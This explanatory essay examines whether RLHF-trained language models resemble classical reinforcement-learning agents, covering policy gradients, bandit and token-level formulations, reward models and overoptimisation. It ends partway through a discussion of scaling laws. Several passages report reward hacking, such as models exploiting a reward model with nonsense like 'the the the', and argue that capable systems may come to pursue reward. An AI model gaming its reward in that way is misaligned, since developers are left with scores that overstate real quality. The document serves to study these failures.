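# Are RLHF-trained language models comparable to classical reinforcement-learning agents?

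## What RLHF does and what a classical reinforcement-learning agent is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is best, train a second network to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until the second network scores its answers highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the developers of most large chat assistants have since used some version of it.

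RLHF comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that developed around game-playing programs, robots and control systems. By the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers had written a good deal about how such systems behave and how they go wrong. Whether any of that work applies to a chat assistant depends on how much the assistant has in common with those systems, and researchers disagree about this. Some regard RLHF as ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual source of reward. Others think that RLHF, as applied to language models, shares little more than a name with the earlier methods.

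### The classical agent

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018, ch. 1), defines the subject as learning which action to take in each situation in order to collect as much reward, expressed as a number, as possible. The learner has to find out which actions are right by trying them. In the more interesting cases, an action also changes the next situation, so some of its consequences come later. Sutton and Barto consider trial-and-error search and delayed reward the two features that most distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of machine learning.

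Take a robot on a floor of nine squares, three by three. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and a charger stands in the top-right corner. At each step the robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Every move costs one point. The episode ends when the robot reaches the charger. (The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the same scoring, −1 per time step, as a common way to train a robot to escape from a maze.)

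The *state* is the information available to the agent at a given moment, here the square it stands on. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For this robot, the policy could be a table with a row for each square and a column for each move. When there are too many states to list, a neural network computes the probabilities instead. The *reward* is the single number the agent receives after each action, here always −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the end of the episode. The shortest path from corner to corner takes four moves, so the best possible return from the start is −4. In tasks that never end, this sum could grow without limit, so designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

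The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its current policy. Suppose that on the square to the left of the charger, the robot moves right half the time and bumps into the wall above it the other half. It needs two tries on average to reach the charger, so the value of that square is −2. If the policy were always to move right, the value would be −1. Reward and value are separate terms because the reward for a single step can be useless as a guide. Every move on this floor has a reward of −1, whether it leads towards the charger or away from it, so only the return distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

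The formal name for a problem of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. "Markov" means that the earlier history does not change these probabilities once the current state and action are known, so it does not matter how the robot reached its current square. Everything that the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. By the textbook's convention, this includes the reward calculation, even if it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task.

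Several families of algorithms can improve the robot's policy. The one that matters for language models is the *policy gradient*. The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, so that actions that went well become more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the newer method, writes the core of the update as

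$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action actually taken, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and $\Psi_t$ measures how well things turned out. If the robot finishes one episode in four moves and another in ten, the returns are −4 and −10. Their average is −7, and measuring each return against it gives +3 and −3. Every move in the short episode then becomes a little more probable and every move in the long one a little less, including any sensible ones. This method is crude, but over many episodes the sensible moves appear more often in the good ones, and the errors in crediting moves average out.

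The rule $p$ does not appear in that formula, and Lambert's derivation shows why. The probability of an episode is a product of terms from the policy and terms from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they do not contain $\theta$. So we can run the algorithm without knowing how the floor works. It also runs on problems that end after a single action, so we cannot tell from the algorithm alone what sort of problem it is solving.

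### The three steps of RLHF, followed through one prompt

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, it samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities. The model is already a policy as defined above, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats it as one from the start.

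Before RLHF, a language model is a poor policy for answering questions because pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, teaches it to continue documents. Lambert gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built with RLHF and other tuning methods, replies with two tidy sentences and stops.

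The RLHF recipe that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. ChatGPT was later trained with largely the same methods. The recipe has three steps. Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon have phases?"

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, people write good answers to prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. The InstructGPT recipe used about ten thousand such examples, according to Lambert. After this training, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text.

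The tuned model produces two explanations of the Moon's phases. Answer A says that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits. Answer B says that the Earth's shadow covers varying amounts of the Moon. B is fluent but wrong, and the labeller picks A. A labeller who knew less astronomy might have picked B, and that choice would also have gone into the data. Developers then build a reward model by modifying a copy of the language model to output one number per answer and training it on many thousands of such choices.

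What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers A to B, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates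 the chance that one beats the other.

The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas the robot's −4 was a count of moves. Ziegler and colleagues fix the scale by convention, shifting and stretching the scores until the original model's answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

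**Policy optimisation.** The language model now answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates the language model. For InstructGPT this was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also learns an estimate of value. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

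The first term is the expected reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ from the current policy $\pi$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. In practice, the program subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from each answer's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if answer A is now four times as likely as it was under the reference model, the deduction is about 0.14, and A's score drops from 1.5 to 1.36. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and part of the dispute over what RLHF is concerns this term.

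The last step can run without labellers. The human judgement about the Moon has gone into the reward model, which now scores answers that nobody has read. For tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, Ziegler and colleagues ran two million prompt-and-answer episodes against a reward model trained on as few as 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers nonetheless preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, also trained against a reward model, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

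The vocabulary of the robot carries over to all this, with some strain in places:

| Term | Robot on the floor | Language model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current square | The prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | One move | The whole answer, or one token |
| Policy | Probabilities of the four moves | The language model |
| Reward | −1 after each move | One score for the finished answer, less the penalty |
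| Return | Sum over the moves to the charger | Usually that same total, with no discounting |
| Value | Expected points still to come | Expected score, given the text so far |

### Checked answers in place of a reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the policy-optimisation step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. If the problem is 17 × 24, the model receives a score of 1 for 408 and 0 for any other answer. Open questions about tone or helpfulness can't be checked this way, so RLHF is still used for them.

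Lambert says he and his colleagues introduced the name with Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method popular. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown dramatically since then.

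Many current models have been trained with both RLHF and RLVR. R1's final stage, for example, combined automatic checks for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general use. It is therefore often hard to tell which method produced a given behavior in a released product. Much of the recent research on reinforcement learning in language models concerns RLVR, and its results may not hold for RLHF, because an exact check and a learned estimate of human preferences can fail in different ways.

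### How the name travelled

Researchers used comparisons to teach goals before they applied the method to chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently proposed "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. These were classical agents, since they acted in a simulator, the simulator responded, and they acted again. Once a network predicted the rewards, Christiano and colleagues had what they called "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", which they solved with existing algorithms.

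Ziegler and colleagues, whose team included three of those authors, applied the approach to language two years later. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles. They kept the human comparisons, the learned reward and the policy gradient, and added the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They replaced the simulator with a dataset of prompts. The program drew a prompt, the model wrote one answer, and the answer received one score. RLHF is therefore often described as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. OpenAI applied the method to summarisation on a larger scale in 2020 and to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022.

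The term "RLHF" is newer than the method. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper now cited as the origin of RLHF used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning", and they find the newer term in papers from 2021 and 2022. By then the leading applications were language models. Writers also applied the new term to earlier experiments with robots and games, which makes the development from those experiments to language models look more continuous than it was.

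The term "RLHF" has also broadened since then. Lambert notes that people use it loosely for several overlapping methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to preference pairs without a separate reward model or new samples. Someone who means DPO when they ask whether RLHF is reinforcement learning is asking about a different procedure from the one that produced InstructGPT.

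### Three questions in one dispute

When researchers argue over whether RLHF-trained models resemble classical agents, they are often answering different questions.

*Is the training procedure reinforcement learning?* Much of this question can be settled without experiments, by examining the algorithm and the problem it is applied to. Sutton and Barto warn in *Introduction* that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods leads to confusion. RLHF clearly uses the methods, but it is much less clear whether the problem it addresses is a reinforcement-learning problem. Kaufmann and colleagues classify RLHF without reservation as a variant of reinforcement learning. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley disagree, stating their position in the title of a 2022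 paper, "RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference", which Korbak (2024) lists among his contributions in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Lambert takes a position in between, teaching RLHF with the full apparatus of reinforcement learning but calling the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL".

*Does the trained model pursue reward?* This question is about what the finished model's choices aim at, if they aim at anything. It is easily confused with the question about the procedure, because the textbook *Introduction* describes maximising total reward as the agent's sole objective. For the robot, that description is harmless shorthand, since nobody supposes that a table of move probabilities wants points. For a model that can write about its own training, it is a substantive claim that only evidence about the model's behaviour or internal workings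 can support. Ajeya Cotra and Michael Cohen have argued that sufficiently capable systems trained on reward would probably come to pursue it. Alex Turner has argued against treating reward as a trained system's goal.

Some results about classical agents may carry over to RLHF-trained language models while others do not. Researchers have proved that certain algorithms find optimal policies, and have also documented many failures, such as agents that collect points by exploiting a loophole and never do the task. One could expect the failures to carry over but not the guarantees. Richard Ngo has drawn on experiments with classical agents to set out the risks of models trained with human feedback, while Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have objected to such inferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, question whether the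 guarantees carry over, and warn that assumptions inherited from control problems can become blind spots when the domain is language.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A researcher can hold that PPO on a reward model is reinforcement learning in the full sense and still deny that the resulting model cares about reward. Turner's objection, for example, is compatible with that view of the training. Another researcher can accept that RLHF is really Bayesian inference and still expect its models to exploit flaws in the reward model, because any procedure that selects strongly enough for a flawed score will tend to find the flaws.

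## Whether writing an answer is a sequence of decisions or a single choice

The comparison with the robot left open whether an action in RLHF is one token or the whole answer. Both descriptions are valid, and much of the argument over whether RLHF is "really" reinforcement learning depends on which one a researcher starts from.

On the token-level reading, answering a prompt is a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current one with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

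The bandit reading treats writing an answer as a single choice. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler picks one of several arms to pull and receives a payout. In a contextual bandit, the gambler gets some information before choosing. Here the prompt is the information and each possible answer is an arm. The payout follows at once, so there is no next state to consider.

### Four tokens, described twice

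Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon shine?" and the model writes "It reflects sunlight" and stops. If each word is one token, the answer has four tokens, counting the end marker. The reward model gives the finished answer 1.5, and the penalty weight β is again 0.1. The token-level reading then has four decisions:

| State | Action | Probability now | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
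|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| Prompt + It | reflects | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| Prompt + It reflects | sunlight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prompt + It reflects sunlight | end marker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.50 |

The rewards add up to 1.41. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reports that open-source PPO programs typically assign rewards this way. The last token receives the reward model's whole score, and each token's reward is reduced by that token's share of the KL penalty.

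The bandit reading has only one decision, and the action is the whole answer. The answer's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144, which is 2.5 times its probability of 0.0576 under the reference model. The penalty is therefore 0.1 × log 2.5, or about 0.09, and the reward is again 1.41.

The two readings also lead to the same training update on average. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so making the whole answer more likely means making its four tokens more likely. A bandit learner weights all four by 1.41. A token-level policy gradient weights each token by the rewards still to come, which are 1.41, 1.43, 1.50 and 1.50. The differences are penalties from earlier tokens, which the choice of the current token can't affect. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the standard proof that such penalties average out of the gradient.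 Cai then derives the general result that the token-level and bandit gradients are equal if the discount factor is 1 and each next state follows with certainty.

### How text differs from a maze

Several features of the token-level process make this agreement possible, and most of them also occur in classical problems. Its transitions are deterministic, as the robot's were. Lambert uses CartPole as a classical example, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and fixed equations give the next state there too. In classical problems, the trainer less often knows the transition rule in advance. With text, the rule is to append the token, so a trainer can return to any half-written answer and try a different continuation.

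Like text generation, a board game scored only as a win or a loss gives a single reward at the end. The robot's task also had no discounting, although many classical tasks use it.

Discounting would give earlier tokens in an answer less credit for its score. With γ = 0.9, the first of the four tokens would get credit for only 1.09 of the final 1.5, while the end marker would get all of it. In an answer of 500 tokens, even γ = 0.99 would leave the first token with less than 1% of the score. Discounting would also favour a short answer over a long one with the same positive score, although the labellers expressed no such preference. Lambert explains that implementations usually set γ to 1 so that the algorithm treats every token as part of the same action. There are exceptions, such as REINFORCE++, which Cai writes with a γ below 1.

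Text differs most from a maze in its states. The robot can reach the middle square by going up and then right, or right and then up, and whatever it learns about that square on one route is useful on the other. A language model can reach the text "It reflects" only by writing "It" and then "reflects". Apart from the prompt, the state consists only of the model's own actions, so the possible texts form a tree whose branches never rejoin. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, compared with nine squares on the floor. A table of values would be useless because the model would hardly ever return to the same long text. It can learn about one text from another only if the network generalises.

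Classical agents sometimes use a history as their state, for example when a robot can't see the whole room and has to remember what it saw earlier. But that history contains observations the robot did not choose, whereas a language model receives nothing new from outside while it writes a single answer without interruption.

### The degenerate-MDP argument

In *RL in Name Only?*, an Arizona State University preprint revised in February 2026, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that writing an answer is a sequence of decisions only in form. They call the token-level MDP degenerate, meaning a special case in which parts of the general definition are redundant. They object in particular to the assumptions that the state is just the past actions joined together and that the algorithm spreads a single final reward evenly over all the tokens.

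In their argument, the prompt is the context. Each token leads with certainty to one next state, which contains the whole history, so producing a complete sequence amounts to picking one arm from the set of all possible sequences. The final reward is that arm's payout. Choosing tokens assembles the arm, whereas a classical agent has to act in an environment that changes around it. They also argue that the training update reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the bandit reading can be right without that claim.

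The setting they analyse is RLVR. They take their formal model from DeepSeek R1, and their algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rates each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Most of their assumptions also hold in RLHF, but not all:

| Assumption | RLVR with GRPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| The state is the text so far | Yes | Yes |
| The next state is certain | Yes | Yes |
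| The reward comes only at the end | Yes, from the automatic check | The reward model's score does, but the KL penalty falls on every token |
| Every token gets equal credit | Yes | No, because PPO learns a value estimate |

The last row leaves PPO with something sequential to learn. Suppose its value estimate is 0.5 for the bare prompt, 0.6 after "It", 1.2 after "reflects" and 1.5 after "sunlight". In the simplest version, ignoring the penalty, each token gets credit for the change in expected score, so the four tokens get 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These credits add up to 1.0, the amount by which the answer beat the model's average for this prompt. A learner that treated the answer as one action would credit all four tokens with 1.0. PPO can therefore identify "reflects" as the word that raised the expected score most, if its value estimates are reasonably accurate. Researchers disagree about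 whether this is worth the trouble. Zhong et al. cite Li et al. and Ahmadian et al., who argue that PPO suits RLHF poorly because transitions are deterministic and the reward covers the whole answer, and that simpler policy-gradient methods do better.

The reduction to a bandit looks mathematically sound, but it is less clear that it shows anything special about language models. Because the floor is deterministic, the robot's whole route, "up, up, right, right", could also count as one arm. This description would fail only if the floor were slippery, because the robot would then have to see where it had landed before choosing its next move. So anyone who thinks a deterministic sequence isn't a reinforcement-learning problem would have to say the same of many mazes. Unlike text, though, a maze has routes that cross, so a learner that scored only whole routes would throw away useful information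 about the squares.

Equal credit is not unique to language either, because the robot's simple policy gradient also assigned equal credit. It comes from the algorithm, so a designer can change it without changing the problem.

Another, simpler reply to the title is that bandits are part of reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto give them a chapter in the field's standard textbook, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a bandit problem is a special case of an MDP. Sutton and Barto consider trial-and-error search and delayed reward the two most distinctive features of reinforcement learning, and a bandit has only the first. "In name only" therefore seems too strong, although standard RLHF does leave out the part of reinforcement learning that deals with delayed consequences.

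The bandit reading is older than the criticism of RLHF. Cai recounts that, before large language models, researchers trained interactive machine-translation systems on noisy and sparse feedback from users. They treated a complete translated sentence as one action and called the problem "bandit structured prediction". The system received a source sentence, produced a translation, got a rating and updated its policy. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between this and RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues connect RLHF to a related literature on "dueling bandits", in which the learner tries two actions and finds out only which one was better, which matches the way labellers compare answers.

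### Rewards for single tokens

One response to the degenerate-MDP argument is to change the reward. Zhong and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is mismatched because it is formulated as a bandit problem but trained with PPO, an algorithm built for problems with many steps. They propose giving PPO a reward for every token.

Scoring each token, rather than only the whole answer, could reduce the number of answers a learner has to try. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and each answer is four tokens long, so there are 10,000 possible answers. A learner that starts with no knowledge and sees only one score per answer may have to try them all. Suppose instead that each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability a strong language model would give it, and that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least 0.1. Once the product of the token probabilities so far falls below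 0.1, the learner can discard every answer with that opening. By Zhong and colleagues' theorem, at most 100 trials are then enough. A real language model doesn't start from nothing, so the theorem overstates the practical gain.

Getting labellers to rate single tokens is hard, so Zhong and colleagues obtain the token rewards indirectly. They first train a copy of the model with DPO on preference pairs. Each token's reward is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the DPO model and its probability under the reference model. The last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model. They then train the model on these rewards with PPO, and call the method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). The rewards come from preference data, so the results concern RLHF and not RLVR.

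They tested it with Llama-3-8B on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges the answers. The figures below are win rates in per cent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Where the reward falls | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Reward model's score on the last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
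| RTO | On every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO by sentence | At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO delayed | All on the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| PPO with shaping | On every token, with the total set back to the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since ordinary PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion alongside the DPO model.

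The three versions of RTO are more informative on this question, because they give any finished answer the same total reward and differ only in when it arrives. They are the same problem on the bandit reading, and their policy gradients would agree with unlimited samples. Yet the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rises from 21 to 27 per cent as the reward moves from the end of the answer to the individual tokens. The shaped version of PPO also suggests that timing matters, because its total is just the reward model's score and it still does about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the gain to this *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning, rather than to any change in the total.

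Token-level rewards make sequential learning useful, but the problem can still be described as a bandit. As long as the current state and chosen token determine the next state, the finished answer fixes every token reward, and the sum of those rewards can be treated as the reward for a single arm. That sum leaves out the individual token rewards, which help the learner.

In a sense, such rewards return to the older practice. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers who apply RLHF to robots and games usually assume that the reward for an episode is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The reward model can then learn to assign reward to the steps that tend to occur in preferred behaviour. Treating the whole answer as one action removes this ability. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a method by Chan and colleagues that recovers some of it by dividing the final score among the tokens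 according to the reward model's attention weights, its internal measure of how much each token contributed.

### When somebody replies

The bandit reading is hard to defend once someone else can add to the text. A user who reads "It reflects sunlight" may say thank you, ask why the Moon is sometimes dark, or object that the Moon makes its own light. The model can't know which reply will come, so the next state is uncertain in the classical sense, and a plan fixed in advance is worse than waiting to see what the user writes.

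An identity from Zhong and colleagues shows exactly where the uncertainty enters:

$$\sum_{h}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h)-V^*(s_1)+\sum_{h}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s_{h+1})\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty, $V^*$ is the value of a state under that policy, and $h$ counts the steps. The left side measures how much more likely this sequence of actions is under $\pi^*$ than under the reference model. The right side contains the total reward, the value of the starting prompt and a sum that measures luck. Each term in that sum is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed.

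When the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, the expected and actual outcomes are the same, so the luck term is zero. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting value, which cancels when they are compared and leaves only each answer's total reward. This is why DPO also follows from the token-level process, although it was originally derived by treating the whole answer as one action. If a user replies between the model's tokens, the luck term is no longer zero and the derivation fails.

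Standard RLHF avoids the difficulty by ending the episode with the answer. Earlier turns may appear in the prompt, but only as fixed text. Lambert describes the usual horizon as a single step and adds that developers can model several turns as a longer horizon. The objection from conversation is therefore correct about conversations, but the standard training procedure can still be read as a bandit problem.

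### What depends on the bandit reading

If standard RLHF is a bandit problem, it gives the model no incentive to influence what happens after the answer ends. The program draws the next prompt from the same dataset however the model explains the Moon. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, say that many RLHF methods simplify the problem by treating prompts as independent. Cai contrasts this with full reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn to reach states in which reward is plentiful. In standard RLHF, an answer earns no extra reward for making the next question easier or bringing the user back tomorrow. Labellers might like answers that sound inviting, and the reward model would then favour them, but the reward would depend on how the answer reads, not on whether anyone returns.

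The bandit reading also explains why simpler methods can compete. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, its main appeal is that the learner doesn't have to explore how the environment behaves, which makes methods such as DPO possible. The learner still has to search for good answers among a vast number of bad ones.

A model may plan ahead even if its training is described as a bandit problem, in which a whole answer is a single action. That answer may be a proof or a thousand-line program, and a good program needs early lines that prepare for later ones. Training that scores only the finished program still favours a model that writes such early lines. The bandit description does not represent this preparation, but the model still produces the tokens in order, each depending on those before it. Choosing between the two formal descriptions of training cannot settle whether the model plans ahead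 as it writes, because that depends on its internal workings.

The worry about flawed rewards also applies under the bandit reading, because producing an answer that the reward model overrates takes only one step. Under this reading, the classical failures that become less likely in standard RLHF are those that need a longer horizon, such as giving up reward now to reach a position that yields more later.

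## How far a learned reward differs from a true one

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued in an August 2024 post that the reward model's flaws separate RLHF from proper reinforcement learning, and he called RLHF "just barely RL". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the post's main passage, and The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports the comparison behind his argument.

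### Karpathy's comparison with AlphaGo

Karpathy's example of real reinforcement learning is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played against itself and was rewarded for winning. He then imagines training the same program with RLHF. People would pick which of two board positions they liked better. About 100,000 such choices would train a reward model, and the program would learn to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

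He expects this to produce a poor Go player, for two reasons. The first is that a position can look strong to people and still lose. The second, which he considers much worse, is that a reward model is a huge neural network trained on a limited number of positions. By accident, it will give very high scores to some bad positions unlike any in its training data, and a program that maximises the score will find them.

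Karpathy thinks both problems carry over to language models. The reward model is a "vibe check" that gives high scores to the kind of answer raters tend to like, which may not solve the problem. After a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, the language model starts to exploit it. He describes models that respond to many prompts with "the the the the", because the reward model happens to score this nonsense highly. Developers can add these answers to the reward model's training data, but the language model will find different ones in the next run, so they have to stop training early.

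Both of Karpathy's reasons concern the reward. He doesn't criticize the update rule, and his imagined Go program runs ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model. His second reason even depends on the algorithm working well, because a weak one would never find the freak positions. He does say that developers can't run the algorithm for long, but that limit also comes from the reward. He still considers RLHF useful because, for example, most labellers would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several.

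Karpathy said that nobody had yet convincingly shown production-grade reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. He asked how anyone would objectively reward a summary, a joke, an answer to a vague question about a software installation, or a translation of Java code into Python.

Karpathy's remark dates from August 2024 and is now partly obsolete. OpenAI released o1 the following month, and Willison (2025) treats that release as the start of RLVR in commercial models. By December 2025 Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, according to Willison (2026), he attributed coding systems' ability to spend an hour restructuring a code base to checkable rewards such as unit tests, and contrasted these with writing, which is much harder to judge. Of the four examples in his 2024 remark, the Java translation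 is now the easiest to reward, because a program can run the translated code against tests, while jokes and summaries must still be judged by a person or by a model of human taste.

Karpathy remained skeptical even with the new method. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports that he later called reinforcement learning's reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, though he expected this kind of training to keep growing.

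### What a reward model takes for granted

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical analysis later published in ACM Computing Surveys, identifies two assumptions behind RLHF. The first is that a function that gives each answer a single number can express what the user wants, and the second is that a machine-learning model can approximate this function.

Go satisfies the first assumption because its rules give every finished game a winner. The assumption is less secure for an explanation of the Moon's phases, since a child and an astronomer may rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The people who judge the finished model also may not be the people whose choices trained the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues compare this mismatch to transfer learning, where an agent has to adapt to a new reward.

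The second assumption depends on the amount of feedback. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an accurate reward model would need an impractical number of judgements. With few judgements and a flexible network, the reward model misgeneralises, giving wrong scores to texts unlike those in its training data. Karpathy's freak Go positions are an example.

A reward model can look reliable before optimisation and still fail under it. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, which only the third answer has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. In ordinary use this reward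 model seems fine, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever appears.

Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. λ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller λ allows stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Share of the overrated answer | Average score | Average true quality |
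|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Gentle optimisation helps because it moves most of the probability from the second answer to the first. Harder optimisation moves it on to the third. The average score rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the score would think the answers kept improving.

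### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers call this pattern reward overoptimisation. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because each new version of the language model writes new answers for them to judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they defined as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

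The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n does not train the language model. Instead, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

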